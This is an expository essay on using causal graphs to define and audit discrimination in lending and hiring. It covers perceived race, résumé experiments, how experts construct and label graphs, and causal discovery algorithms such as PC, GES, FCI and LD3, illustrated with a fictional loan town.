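*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) proposed studying perceptions of a trait instead of the trait itself. The cause is then what an employer or police officer believes about someone's race, and an experimenter can change that belief.

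The cause also occurs at a particular time, which Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, places at the moment the decision-maker first perceives the trait. An analyst can hold earlier facts fixed, but anything recorded later may reflect that perception. In a 2015 case that Kohler-Hausmann discusses, a judge rejected an analysis of 20,059 traffic-stop forms partly because it did not account for the seriousness of each driver's conduct. On Greiner and Rubin's approach, adjusting for seriousness could hide discrimination, since a deputy may judge the same conduct differently if the driver looks Latino.

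The best-known experiments of this kind use résumés. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, some typical of white Americans and some of Black Americans. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, and that a better résumé helped more when the name was white. Qualifications cannot explain the gap because the names were assigned at random.

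The experiment covers only one of the routes by which race can affect hiring:

race → hiring

race → qualifications → hiring

The researchers closed the lower route by giving both groups the same qualifications. Perceived race can't replace race at the start of that route either. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that an employer's perception of a candidate today did not affect how she got her present qualifications. Nor did it affect where she lives or the jobs she has held.

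Suppose researchers sent the town's lender pairs of applications that differed only in having a man's or a woman's name. The lender considers only income and neighbourhood, so it would treat both applications in each pair alike. The experiment would correctly show no arrow from sex to the decision, but it would miss the ten-point penalty for living in Riverside, which accounts for a third of the gap between men and women.

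Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that the perception approach has trouble even with the direct route, because a decision-maker does not perceive a person's race separately from the rest of the file. They cite a psychological study in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing was Black. They also imagine a prosecutor reading about two men, one Black and one white, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the location unsurprising for the Black man and odd for the white man, so giving the files the same location makes them differ in another respect.

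A researcher therefore has to decide which similarities entitle people to equal treatment, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call a normative choice. They accept that résumé experiments reveal discrimination, but argue that they do so only because readers already believe that applicants with equal résumés deserve equal responses. They are right that the word "discrimination" depends on such a belief, but an employer can measure whether names affect its callbacks without holding that belief or settling what race is.

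### Changing the signal

Weinberger describes the name on a résumé as a *signal* of race. The experimenter replaces it with a name that the applicant would plausibly have had if she were white. The replacement is informative because names are correlated with race outside the experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from birth records and surveyed people about which race they associated with each one. They left out Maurice and Jerome, disproportionately Black names that respondents did not perceive as Black.

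This approach keeps race in the graph as the start of the path through qualifications, although changing the name on a résumé does not measure the effect along that path. It doesn't require anyone to know who read the résumé or when. It also covers studies in which nobody alters a signal of race. In 2006, for example, Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that police cannot see a driver's race in the dark. Under that assumption, a larger racial disparity by day would suggest that officers were using race.

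The two approaches can disagree about mistakes. Suppose an employer rejects a white applicant because of a false belief that he is Black. Weinberger suggests that this may not count as racial discrimination, since the signal did not track the applicant's race, but admits that this conclusion is controversial. A rule about decisions should probably follow the perception approach, because the employer relied on race just as much as if the belief had been true.

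Names can also signal more than race. *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* (Rose, 2022) compares the names Bria and Tamika. About 80% of the children given either name are Black, but mothers of children named Bria are nearly four times as likely to have some college education. In a survey, fewer than 30% of people associated Bria with being Black, while close to 90% did for Tamika. An employer who rejects Tamika may therefore be responding to class as well as race. On the constructivist view, beliefs about class may be part of how people perceive race, so it is not clear that a researcher should try to remove the class signal.

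Weinberger concedes that the method breaks down when there are too many signals. After the first presidential debate of 2016, some academics staged a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. People may read a man's smile differently from a woman's, so this reaction does not show that viewers of the real debate ignored gender. A fairer test might have him smile less, but then his other gestures would need adjusting too, and it is unclear where to stop. Job interviews raise the same difficulty, so such experiments are much more convincing for written applications.

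### Deciding what belongs to the category

Mossé and colleagues accept that race consists partly of other features, but deny that this prevents it from being a cause. They compare race with colour. A bird trained to peck at red things will peck at a crimson one. The object's redness causes the bird to peck, even though nobody can change the object from red to blue without also changing its shade. They argue that race is likewise a high-level description of more detailed features, and that it affects an outcome if changing those features changes the outcome.

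The analyst has to state which features those are, and Mossé and colleagues call this statement an *alignment*. Different alignments can lead to different verdicts on the same lender. If living where women live is part of being a woman in the town, neighbourhood belongs inside the node for sex, and the Riverside penalty is a direct effect of sex. If it is not, neighbourhood is a mediator and the effect is indirect. The method makes the analyst's choice explicit, but people still have to argue about it on moral and empirical grounds.

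One can read the graph more cautiously, as a convention for sorting reasons. The arrow S → M then means only that income differs between women and men, so that someone has to decide whether lenders may use it. Bothmann and colleagues treat sex and ethnicity as causes, but they too say that society has to negotiate which consequences of a protected attribute a decision should disregard. Their example is education, which ethnicity may influence but never determines alone.

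This reading avoids the objection but rules out every calculation that changes someone's sex. It therefore cannot support counterfactual fairness or an estimate of how much of a gap passes through income. Labelling paths as fair or unfair does not avoid the objection, because path-specific methods still switch race between Black and white at the top of a fixed diagram (essay in Phenomenal World, 2019).

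### A node for each attribute

An analyst who wants to keep the causal reading should say exactly what each protected node records. A single node called "sex" or "religion" can combine several things with different causes:

| Attribute | What the node could record | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Sex at birth | The entry on the birth certificate | None that a lender would record |
| Perceived sex | What the decision-maker believes | Sex at birth, first name, voice, clothing |
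| Disability | A condition and when it began, with a separate node for what an employer knows | Age, accidents, earlier work |
| Religion | Affiliation, together with observance | Parents' religion, marriage |
| Marital status | Status on the day of the application | Age, earlier income, religion |

Other variables also influence perceived race. Rose cites an experiment in which people were more likely to classify a face as white if the person wore a suit rather than a janitor's overalls. Self-reported race can change too. Between the 2000 and 2010 censuses, 6% of Americans changed their answers on race or Hispanic origin, and another study linked such changes to marriage, job loss and imprisonment. Many of the people who changed their answers may come from mixed families. Still, a graph may need an arrow from earlier income to perceived race as well as one from race to income, and the analyst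 then needs separate nodes for different dates to avoid a loop.

The choice of protected node can reopen the loophole that let a lender use the religion of an applicant's parents. If the only protected node is perceived sex, an applicant's first name would count as neutral because it is a cause of perceived sex rather than an effect. Adding a protected node for sex at birth, with an arrow to first name, closes the loophole.

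The main danger with religion is defining the node too narrowly. An employer might ignore affiliation but reject everyone who is unavailable on Sunday mornings. If the graph shows observance as a separate mediator, someone could class it as permitted and overlook that it is part of the religion. Including observance in the protected node prevents this, but an employer that really needs Sunday staff would then need an explicit exception.

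The choice of nodes can decide whether a direct effect exists, even when the facts about the employee are the same. Weinberger discusses a man whose employer fires him for being married to a man. If the graph has one node for his sex and another for his spouse's sex, changing only his sex produces a woman married to a man, who keeps her job, so sex has a direct effect. If the second node instead records whether the marriage is a same-sex one, changing only his sex produces a woman married to a woman, who also loses her job, so sex has no direct effect. The U.S. Supreme Court made the first of these comparisons when it applied Title VII to sexual orientation in 2020.

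### What is left of the rule on parents

The objection does not affect the ban on inputs. A reviewer can change only the neighbourhood on an application and run the lender's software again. If the decision changes, the software uses neighbourhood, whatever the reason so many women live in Riverside. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) describe a similar ban, under which a predictor may be any function of the features other than the protected attribute. Their argument concerns arrows out of sex, and this kind of ban does not require any such arrows.

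The neutral class is less secure, because calling a variable neutral means claiming that sex has no effect on it. An institution that accepts the objection could drop the class and approve every input by name, so that the rule becomes

Pa(D) ⊆ A

This means more work for whoever compiles the list, but no one has to say what sex causes.

The original definition of justifiable fairness can no longer be used, because it hypothetically switches everyone's sex, but an analyst can still run the related test on training data, which takes women and men as they are.

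A ban on inputs is also much easier to apply to software than to people. An employer can delete names from résumés before anyone reads them, but it can't make an interviewer forget that the applicant is a woman or stop that knowledge from affecting how the interviewer interprets her answers.

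## How experts draw the graph

Many causal graphs in research on discrimination are only illustrations. Bothmann and colleagues, for example, drew a graph of German loan data in which gender affects savings and loan size. They said that neither evidence nor expert knowledge justified exactly that graph. An illustration can explain a method, but a lender that relies on a graph needs a reason for each arrow.

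Epidemiologists use causal graphs to decide which differences between patients to adjust for, so they have published procedures for drawing them. However, they often don't document how they drew a graph. In *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, Deng and Du (2026) found that 15% of 72 published graphs cited evidence for their arrows and 15% reported involving experts.

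### From the moment of decision to the labels

Experts first choose the outcome node and the moment of decision. For a lender, the outcome node is usually loan approval. The moment could be when a loan officer opens the application or when the officer signs the refusal, and the choice matters if anything happens in between.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, give the example of a company whose interviewers score one group unfairly. An analyst who looks only at decisions made after the interview takes the score as given and misses the discrimination. Using records of traffic stops in New Orleans, Rahmattalabi and Xiang estimated that being perceived as Black raised a driver's chance of arrest by 8.2 percentage points when measured from the decision to search, and by 3.9 points when measured from the decision to arrest.

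Next, the experts list the variables and when each one takes its value. In *Reflection on modern methods*, Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022) advise choosing variables regardless of what data exist and defining them narrowly, as "years of schooling" instead of "education". On a loan graph, "income" might become "income in the twelve months before the application", because later income may depend on whether the applicant got the loan. In *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*, Ferguson, McCann and colleagues (2019) would include any variable that influences at least two others, so inherited wealth belongs on the list even if no lender asks about it.

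With these times, the experts can sort the variables into *tiers*, from earliest to latest, and rule out arrows that run backwards. If τ(X) is the tier of a variable X, the rule in *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) is:

X → Y is forbidden if τ(X) > τ(Y)

Sorting variables into tiers by time cannot show that an arrow exists, and it places no limits on arrows between variables in the same tier. In *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024), the most detailed ordering of a set of health data has seven tiers, but sex, age and income are all in the first, so time order alone does not rule out an arrow from income to sex.

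Experts don't need to put every pair of variables in time order. *Do we become wiser with time?* (2023) gives the example of birth weight and length of pregnancy, which take their values at the same moment. Experts could disagree about which comes first, but in that example an algorithm can direct every arrow without being given an order for the two.

Experts can also forbid or require arrows for reasons other than time. The worked example in *A practical guide to causal discovery with cohort data* (2021) forbids arrows between country, sex and age, and requires arrows from country and sex to every other variable. Requiring an arrow from sex to everything would be a poor start for a discrimination rule because it would leave no neutral variables. Lenders would then need permission to use even the variables that sex does not affect.

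For each remaining pair of variables, the experts ask whether changing one would change the other if all the rest stayed fixed. Rodrigues and colleagues recommend starting with every possible arrow and asking which ones to remove, because leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than including one. *DoWhy* (2021) warns that experts sometimes confuse correlation with causation, and suggests that software could help by showing them what-if scenarios.

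Ferguson and colleagues test each arrow in both directions with four questions. Does the cause come before the effect? Is the link plausible? Does any theory support it? Would the effect differ if everyone had one value of the cause rather than another? They may delete an arrow that fails on timing or plausibility, but not one that merely lacks a theory. They record their reasoning in a written log.

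A lender can't use their last question unchanged, because it doesn't hold other variables fixed. For example, they ask whether teenagers would drink a different amount if all were male than if all were female. In the first loan town, that kind of question would produce an arrow from sex to repayment, although sex affects repayment only through income. Making the same mistake about the lender's decision would amount to falsely accusing the lender of disparate treatment.

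The arrows should be complete before anyone labels the variables as permitted or forbidden, because labels give people a reason to misstate the facts. For example, a lender needs no permission to use a neutral variable, so a lender that wants to consider loan size has an interest in denying that sex affects it. Labelling last does not remove that interest, but the lender will find it harder to change an arrow that is already on record.

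### The loan graph, arrow by arrow

The first loan town has five variables, which make ten pairs and twenty possible arrows. Sex goes in the first tier, income and neighbourhood in the second, the decision in the third and repayment in the fourth. The tiers rule out the nine arrows that point from a later tier to an earlier one, which leaves eleven to consider.

| Possible arrows | What settles the question | Drawn? |
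|---|---|---|
| S → M | Research on women's and men's wages and careers | Yes |
| S → N | The housing co-operative's admission rules | Yes |
| S → D | The lender's software, which never receives sex | No |
| S → R | Repayment by women and men with the same income | No |
| M → N and N → M | Research on why people in the town move and where they work | No |
| M → D and N → D | The lender's scoring formula | Yes |
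| M → R | Repayment records and household budgets | Yes |
| N → R | Repayment in each neighbourhood by people with the same income | No |
| D → R | The definition of R as whether the applicant would repay if granted the loan | No |

If R instead meant the repayments in the lender's books, the experts would have to require the arrow D → R, because only people who receive a loan can repay it.

Documents and definitions determine five of the eleven arrows, including all three into the decision. The other six require expertise. Once the graph is complete, the rule's author permits income to influence the decision and forbids neighbourhood from doing so, which removes N → D from the policy graph.

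### Evidence for the arrows

An expert on lending may know very little about why women in the town earn less. That is a question for social science. Useful evidence includes wage surveys that compare people with the same training, studies that follow parents' careers after a birth, and experiments that vary the name on a résumé. A documented mechanism, such as the co-operative's admission rule, is even better evidence.

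A gap among the lender's own applicants is weaker evidence. If women with high incomes mostly borrow from another bank, the women who apply to this one will have lower incomes than the men, even if sex has no effect on income in the town.

A lender can use its repayment records as evidence about the true outcome. An employer can carry out a *validation study*, which compares applicants' test scores with their later performance at work, or a *job analysis*, which establishes what workers do and which skills they need. If a job analysis of a warehouse found that workers lift heavy boxes all day, that would support drawing an arrow from strength to performance and using a strength test, but not requiring a minimum height.

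A validation study usually measures a correlation, which is not enough to justify drawing an arrow. If everyone in the first loan town received a loan, a simple study would find that neighbourhood predicts repayment, although neighbourhood has no effect on it. Validation studies are also limited by selective labels, because employers can observe the performance only of people they hired.

The institution should therefore ask different experts about different parts of the graph. *Do we become wiser with time?* recommends the same in child health, where experts on early life, rather than experts on children's lifestyles, should fill in the earliest part of the graph.

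*Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) explains when such partial graphs are compatible. One graph can contain more information about a variable than the other, as long as the two agree about which of their shared variables cause it. In the paper's example, two experts on famine agree that rainfall affects crop yields, and one adds that political conflict can directly affect famine. Similarly, a sociologist's arrows from sex to income and neighbourhood would combine easily with a credit analyst's arrow from income to repayment. But if the sociologist also thought that living in Hillside led to better-paid work, and the analyst's graph included neighbourhood and income without an arrow from neighbourhood to income, they would have to resolve the disagreement before merging their graphs.

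### Who takes part and how much they disagree

Rodrigues and colleagues invited 20 people to a workshop on how online consultations with family doctors affect hospital use. Six were health care professionals, six were researchers, three were patients, and the rest came from industry and the health service's commissioning bodies. The organisers also drew their own graph from published studies.

One of the workshop groups and the organisers together named 15 common causes of online consultation and hospital use, but only seven appeared on both lists. Six were only on the organisers' list, including gender and the doctor's experience, and the other two, the patient's level of English and digital literacy, were only on the workshop group's list. The final graph included all 15.

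The overlap may be small partly because the workshop was rushed. It lasted two and a half hours, and the organisers had to finish the graph themselves. Participants may have left out a variable because they didn't think of it in a half-hour discussion. Still, when the organisers worked from published studies, they missed two obstacles that patients and staff may meet every week. A lender should likewise ask people who have applied for its loans, as well as its own analysts, which variables to include.

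Collecting views separately makes disagreement easier to see. *Building causal models in pain research* describes a project that built one graph from the literature, one with researchers and one with people who live with chronic pain, then combined them. In *Central venous catheter infections*, researchers interviewed clinicians one at a time for about 45 minutes before bringing experts together. Collecting views separately first should also make it harder for the most senior person to decide every arrow.

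Nobody seems to have measured on any scale how much experts disagree about discrimination graphs. Ferrara cites Rahmattalabi and Xiang when saying that experts may disagree, but their paper does not measure disagreement. They observe that analysts usually accept a list of "legitimate" factors supplied by, for example, experts, and that this list strongly affects the conclusions.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang would avoid the dispute by treating as legitimate everything that happens before the decision-maker first perceives the protected attribute. They acknowledge that this leaves earlier discrimination undetected. It would also let the town's lender use neighbourhood, which the rule's author wanted to prevent.

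The little evidence available suggests that experts agree more easily on causal facts than on labels. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) report that two experts agreed somewhat more closely on arrows than on labels. The clinicians in *Urinary tract infections in children* found many arrows uncontroversial because one event clearly, and often visibly, followed another. Discrimination graphs have fewer such arrows, because effects like that of sex on income cannot be observed directly.

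A single disputed arrow can change what people expect from a decision. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) compares two parties whose graphs of credit risk are the same, except that one has an arrow from age directly to risk and the other has age affecting risk only through other variables. The parties predicted different risks when the experiment set everyone's age to 26 or 43. An arrow from gender to credit risk can lead to the same kind of disagreement.

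*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty about facts, which better data or more expertise may reduce, from disagreement about values. When the facts remain uncertain, the paper proposes keeping the competing graphs and recording on a "Causal Card" whether the conclusion holds under each.

Many factual disputes do not affect what the rule on parents allows. Experts may disagree about whether income affects where people live, but the lender may not use neighbourhood either way. A dispute about whether sex affects loan size does matter, because the answer determines whether loan size is neutral.

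Voting on each arrow separately can produce a loop, which the graph cannot contain. Suppose three experts consider health, occupation and income. One thinks health affects occupation and occupation affects income. Another thinks occupation affects income and income affects health. The third thinks income affects health and health affects occupation. Each arrow gets two votes out of three, and together the arrows form a loop. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) proposes asking many experts about pairs of variables and then finding the graph that best fits all their answers. This avoids the problem if the search considers only graphs without loops. Recording health and income at particular dates may also resolve the dispute, because all three experts could be right about different years.

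### The Policy Card

Experts have no special authority over labels, so an institution needs a separate procedure for assigning them. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for models trained on data that several institutions hold separately, such as a bank, an employer and a credit bureau. The procedure classifies each feature as unaffected by the protected attribute, a permitted mediator or an impermissible proxy. These correspond to the neutral, permitted and forbidden variables in the loan towns example.

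A named group assigns the roles. It includes an institutional policy board, experts in the field, at least one representative of the people affected and, where there is one, a regulator or compliance lead. The group starts with a dictionary of what each feature means and how the institution measures it, and a computer-generated ranking of features by how strongly they depend on the protected attribute. It may also consider statutes, institutional policies, professional guidelines, statements from stakeholders and statistical checks. The group must give a written reason for any departure from the ranking.

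The result is a *Policy Card* for the dataset, with a version number, a date, the names of those responsible, and the reasons and evidence for each role. It includes a file that the training software can read. An individual or auditor can challenge a role, and the group must then review the evidence and log its decision. The group also reviews the whole card on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, and whenever the features, population or policy change substantially.

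Wasif and colleagues did not test the card with a real board. In their experiment on German credit data, with age as the protected attribute, they assigned the roles directly from the ranking. The features most closely related to age, including employment and housing, were labelled proxies, those in the middle permitted, and those at the bottom unaffected. These roles are based only on correlation, and a weak correlation does not show that age has no effect on a feature.

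The number of dependents, for instance, counts as unaffected by age in that experiment, even though people tend to have children as they get older. In a separate worked example, Wasif and colleagues class the number of dependents as an impermissible proxy and permit length of employment. The example is only an illustration, but a real lender with two such lists would not know which to follow. If each list had a version number and written reasons, the lender would at least know which was current and why the roles had changed.

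Splitting the role into two entries, one for the fact and one for the judgement, could improve the card. For neighbourhood in the loan town, the factual entry would record that sex affects neighbourhood through the co-operative's admission rules and that neighbourhood does not affect repayment. The judgement entry would record that lenders may not use neighbourhood, and on whose authority. Someone could then challenge either entry without reopening the other.

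The proposal also leaves the institution with much of the control because it does not require an outsider to hear appeals. That is acceptable for variables the law does not address, where the institution can be stricter than it has to be. If the law requires a justification, the group's label is only the institution's opinion, and a court may disagree.

### Fewer questions with clusters

Asking experts about every pair of variables becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. The published health graphs in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* had 12 variables on average. A lender with 300 inputs would have 44,850 pairs, and at a minute each, the experts would need about 19 working weeks. If they sorted the inputs into 15 groups, they would have only 105 pairs of groups and could finish in an afternoon.

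In a *cluster graph*, each node is a group of variables, and an arrow runs from one group to another if any variable in the first affects any variable in the second. Experts can therefore say that work history affects finances without deciding which job affected which debt. A looser form of this is already in use, and 17% of the published health graphs had at least one node that combined several variables. Ferguson and colleagues suggest merging variables if theory treats them as parts of one concept, or if they have the same arrows in and out.

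A discrimination rule also requires all the variables in a cluster to have the same label. If the town's experts merged income and neighbourhood into "circumstances", the graph would have a single arrow from circumstances to the decision, and nobody could permit the influence of one without the other.

Clusters can also create loops. Suppose schooling affects income, and income affects savings. If the experts group schooling and savings as "background", background affects income and income affects background. They would have to separate schooling from savings.

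Even a graph without loops can suggest paths that do not exist. Suppose a cluster called "finances" contains income and existing debt, which are unrelated. Sex affects income, and the lender looks only at debt. The cluster graph reads

S → finances → D

although sex has no effect on the decision.

*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, published by Yoichi Chikahara in February 2026, describes a way to train a fair model despite this loss of detail. The method starts with clusters the user has chosen and applies an algorithm that Anand and colleagues published in 2025. The algorithm infers the connections between clusters from the data, but often cannot determine the direction of an arrow. To deal with misleading paths, it also records whether two clusters are connected through a third only when the third is free to vary, only when it is held fixed, or not at all.

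The method then lists the possible causes of the protected attribute's cluster, given the arrows whose direction is uncertain. Each possibility implies a different set of clusters to adjust for when estimating how the protected attribute affects the model's predictions. If the cluster graph is too coarse to provide a valid set, the method splits the problematic clusters into single variables and learns the graph again. Training then minimises

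prediction error + λ × max(gap₁, …, gap_M)

Under each of the M possibilities, the gap is an estimate of how much predictions would differ if someone changed the protected attribute while holding the permitted variables fixed. The user sets λ, the weight on fairness. Because the formula uses the largest gap, the model has to be reasonably fair whichever possibility is true.

Chikahara compared the cluster method with two others that learn arrows between individual variables. On the German credit data, its unfairness score was 0.065, against 0.082 and 0.151 for the others, with about the same predictive performance. On *Adult*, all three scored about the same on fairness, and the cluster method predicted better. The true graphs of these datasets are unknown, so the scores rely on graphs from earlier papers. On artificial data with 45 variables in 15 clusters, the cluster method's average unfairness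 was 0.020, against 0.040 and 0.052, though results varied widely between datasets.

In the artificial data, the clusters were random groups of three variables. The experiment therefore shows that clustering can help even when the groups have no meaning, but it does not test whether groups chosen by experts work better. The method also assumes that the data include every common cause, and experts would still have to judge whether they do.

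A lender bound by the rule on parents could not use the method as it stands, because the model can use every feature, including forbidden ones, as long as the estimated effect of the protected attribute stays small. The lender would first have to remove the forbidden inputs, which requires knowing what is in each cluster.

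## What algorithms can learn about the graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms infer a graph's arrows from data, mainly by checking which variables remain related among people who are alike in other respects. A lender with thousands of past applications could try using one instead of asking experts to draw the graph. But the resulting graph would show what did influence the lender's decisions, including any discrimination, rather than what the rule allows to influence them. In the first loan town, for example, the lender marks down applicants from Riverside, so a good algorithm would find an arrow from neighbourhood to the decision, which is evidence that the lender breaks the rule.

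In *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) used an algorithm to learn a causal graph from Dutch census records of 60,421 people. The graph had an arrow from sex to having a well-paid occupation. Among people with the same education and age group, men were between 6 and 44 percentage points more likely than women to have one. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the data contained discrimination against women. However, a person's occupation results from many decisions by employers and workers, so the arrow does not show who discriminated.

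Repayment records can show which variables affect the true outcome. If the town's lender had lent to everyone, an algorithm would connect repayment to income but not to neighbourhood. The lender could cite the link with income to defend using it, and a regulator could cite the missing link with neighbourhood to show that the neighbourhood penalty serves no purpose. But an arrow into repayment does not make a variable permissible either. If sex directly affected repayment in another town, the law could still forbid lenders there to consider it.

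A lender that uses software to make decisions can find the arrows into its decision by reading its own formula. Learning the graph from data is more useful when people make the decisions, when an outsider has only the records, or when the arrow in question is elsewhere in the graph, such as the one from sex to income.

### The PC algorithm on three variables

Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published the PC algorithm in 1991, and researchers still compare other algorithms with it. Suppose the town's lender no longer uses neighbourhood and approves 75% of applicants with high incomes and 15% of those with low incomes. Its data on 2,000 applicants contain sex (S), income (M) and the decision (D).

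PC starts with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes a line if the two variables are independent, either in the whole dataset or among people with the same values of other variables. It tests the whole dataset first, then groups people by one other variable at a time, then by two, and so on.

| Test | What the data show | Line |
|---|---|---|
| S and M | 60% of men and 40% of women have high incomes | Keep |
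| M and D | The lender approves 75% of high earners and 15% of low earners | Keep |
| S and D | The lender approves 51% of men and 39% of women | Keep |
| S and D, at the same income | Approval rates are the same for men and women | Delete |
| S and M, given the same decision | Among approved applicants, 88% of men and 77% of women have high incomes | Keep |
| M and D, within the same sex | High earners do better among both men and women | Keep |

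This leaves S — M — D, without arrowheads. To find directions, PC searches for *colliders*, variables with arrows coming from two others that have no line between them. It can identify a collider because the two causes are unrelated in the whole dataset but related among people with the same value of the collider. College II, described earlier, has this pattern, so PC would draw arrows from sex and qualification to department.

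Sex and the decision are related overall but unrelated among people with the same income, so income is not a collider. In larger graphs, PC then directs any line that would create a loop or an extra collider if it pointed the other way. With only these three variables, it can't direct either line.

### Three graphs that fit the same data

PC stops there because three graphs remain possible:

S → M → D

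S ← M → D

S ← M ← D

Each implies that sex and the decision are independent given income, and none implies any other independence. They also fit any dataset equally well, because the same probabilities can be written in three ways:

P(S) P(M | S) P(D | M) = P(M) P(S | M) P(D | M) = P(D) P(M | D) P(S | M)

The first two expressions are equal because P(S) P(M | S) and P(M) P(S | M) are both the probability of a given sex and income occurring together. The same reasoning, applied to income and the decision, shows that the third is equal to them. Graphs that imply the same independencies form an *equivalence class*, and independence tests cannot distinguish between them, no matter how many applicants the data include.

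Knowledge from outside the data can rule out some of these graphs. If S records sex at birth, nothing else in the lender's data causes it. The second and third graphs both have an arrow from income to sex, so only S → M → D remains. The tiers that experts draw up rule out arrows in the same way. But if sex affected both income and neighbourhood, knowing that no other variable in the data causes sex would not settle the direction of a line between those two.

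A variable can safely be treated as neutral if sex does not affect it in any graph in the class, so it is not always necessary to settle the direction of every arrow. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) tested models based on this idea on artificial data, with equivalence classes learned by an algorithm. On graphs with 10 variables and 20 arrows, average unfairness was 0.264 for a model that used every variable, 0.203 for one that left out only the protected attribute, and 0.079 for the most cautious model. The last figure would have been zero if the class had been learned perfectly. Artificial data are an easy test because they can be made to satisfy the algorithm's assumptions.

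### GES and FCI

Greedy Equivalence Search, or GES, compares whole graphs by a score instead of testing one independence at a time. A common choice is

score = log-likelihood − (k/2) × ln(n)

The log-likelihood measures how well the graph fits the data, k is the number of probabilities the graph needs, and n is the number of records. With 2,000 applicants, each extra probability lowers the score by 3.8 points.

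GES starts with no lines and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most. In the three-variable example, connecting income to the decision adds 387 points, and connecting sex to income then adds 36. A line between sex and the decision would have added 11 points at the start, but once income is in the graph, it no longer improves the fit and would lower the score by 7.6, so GES leaves it out. GES then checks whether deleting any line would raise the score, finds that none would, and returns the same equivalence class as PC.

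Both algorithms assume that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. Fast Causal Inference, or FCI, drops this assumption. It begins much like PC but runs further tests and uses more kinds of mark:

- A → B means that A influences B.
- A ↔ B means that a hidden common cause affects both.
- A ∘→ B means that B does not influence A, but the data do not settle whether A influences B, a hidden cause affects both, or both are true.

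Given the added knowledge that no recorded variable causes sex, FCI returns S ∘→ M → D for the three loan variables. It can orient the second edge because the first edge has an arrowhead at income and income is not a collider.

A rule about which variables may be parents of the decision is harder to apply to a graph learned by FCI, because its arrows can stand for indirect influence. An arrow from sex to the decision means that sex influences the decision, but possibly only through income, so a reviewer cannot take the arrow as proof of disparate treatment.

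### Hidden causes, missing applicants and small samples

Adding numbers to the earlier example of inherited wealth shows how a hidden cause can produce a false arrow. Suppose half of the men and half of the women have inherited wealth. The lender knows who they are when it decides, but its records do not show this. Inherited wealth raises the chance of a high income from 40% to 80% for men and from 20% to 60% for women. The lender never considers sex. Among high earners, it approves 90% of those with inherited wealth and 60% of those without. Among low earners, it approves 40% of those with inherited wealth and 10% of those without.

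Among high earners, three quarters of the women and two thirds of the men are wealthy, so the lender approves 82.5% of the women and 80% of the men. Among low earners, it approves 20% of the women and 17.5% of the men. Because sex still predicts the decision at a given income, PC would keep the line between sex and the decision and, given that nothing causes sex, draw it as the arrow S → D. PC would usually miss the difference with 2,000 applicants but almost certainly detect it with 100,000, so collecting more data makes this mistake more likely.

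Data limited to accepted applicants cause different problems. Every row has the same decision, so an algorithm cannot find any arrow into the decision. Selection also creates relations that do not exist among all applicants. In the first town, income and neighbourhood are unrelated among women. But among the women the original lender accepted, 82% of those in Riverside had high incomes, against 73% in Hillside, because low-income applicants from Riverside were less likely to get a loan than those from Hillside. Given enough loans, PC would wrongly draw a line between income and neighbourhood.

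The arrows into repayment can be wrong too. A lender might approve everyone from Hillside but only people with savings from Riverside, without recording who has savings. Suppose half the applicants in each neighbourhood have savings, and 90% of those with savings would repay, compared with 70% of those without. The lender's records would then show repayment rates of 80% in Hillside and 90% in Riverside. An algorithm would draw an arrow from neighbourhood to repayment, although moving house would not change anyone's ability to repay. FCI can in principle allow for this selection of borrowers, but it then leaves more of the graph undecided.

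Small samples mostly cause algorithms to miss arrows. With 100 applicants, half of them women, a test with the usual 5% threshold would miss the relation between sex and income about half the time. PC would then delete the line between them, and income would look like a neutral variable.

Even a large dataset can leave few people in each group when an algorithm divides them by many variables. Zhang and colleagues also studied 65,123 records from *Adult* and found an arrow from sex to income. They then compared men and women within 376 groups whose members shared all other attributes. The gap exceeded 5 points in men's favour in 90 groups and in women's favour in 49, but averaged only 0.4 points. Chance could explain many of the large gaps if the groups were small.

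They had also reduced every attribute to two values, which cut PC's running time from 75 minutes to 52 seconds. Merging values in this way can also create false arrows. If the men in the "high education" category have more advanced degrees than the women, sex will help predict income within that category even if it has no direct effect on income.

### Looking only for the decision's parents

An audit for direct discrimination does not need the whole graph. Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, introduced an algorithm called LD3 that looks only for the parents of the outcome node. With sex as the protected attribute, it works as follows:

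1. Discard any variable that is unrelated to both sex and the decision, and any whose relation to the decision disappears among people of the same sex.
2. Set aside any variable that is unrelated to sex overall but related to it among people who received the same decision. Such a variable may be a separate cause of the decision.
3. Check whether each remaining variable is still related to the decision among people who are alike in sex and in all the other variables not yet discarded. If so, it is a parent.
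4. Check the variables set aside in step 2 in a similar way, comparing people who are also alike in the parents found in step 3.
5. Check whether sex is still related to the decision among people who are alike in the parents from step 3. If so, draw an arrow from sex to the decision.

In the first loan town, income and neighbourhood both pass step 3. Men and women with the same income and neighbourhood have the same approval rate, so LD3 correctly draws no arrow from sex to approval. The number of tests LD3 runs grows in proportion to the number of variables, whereas the number PC runs can grow exponentially.

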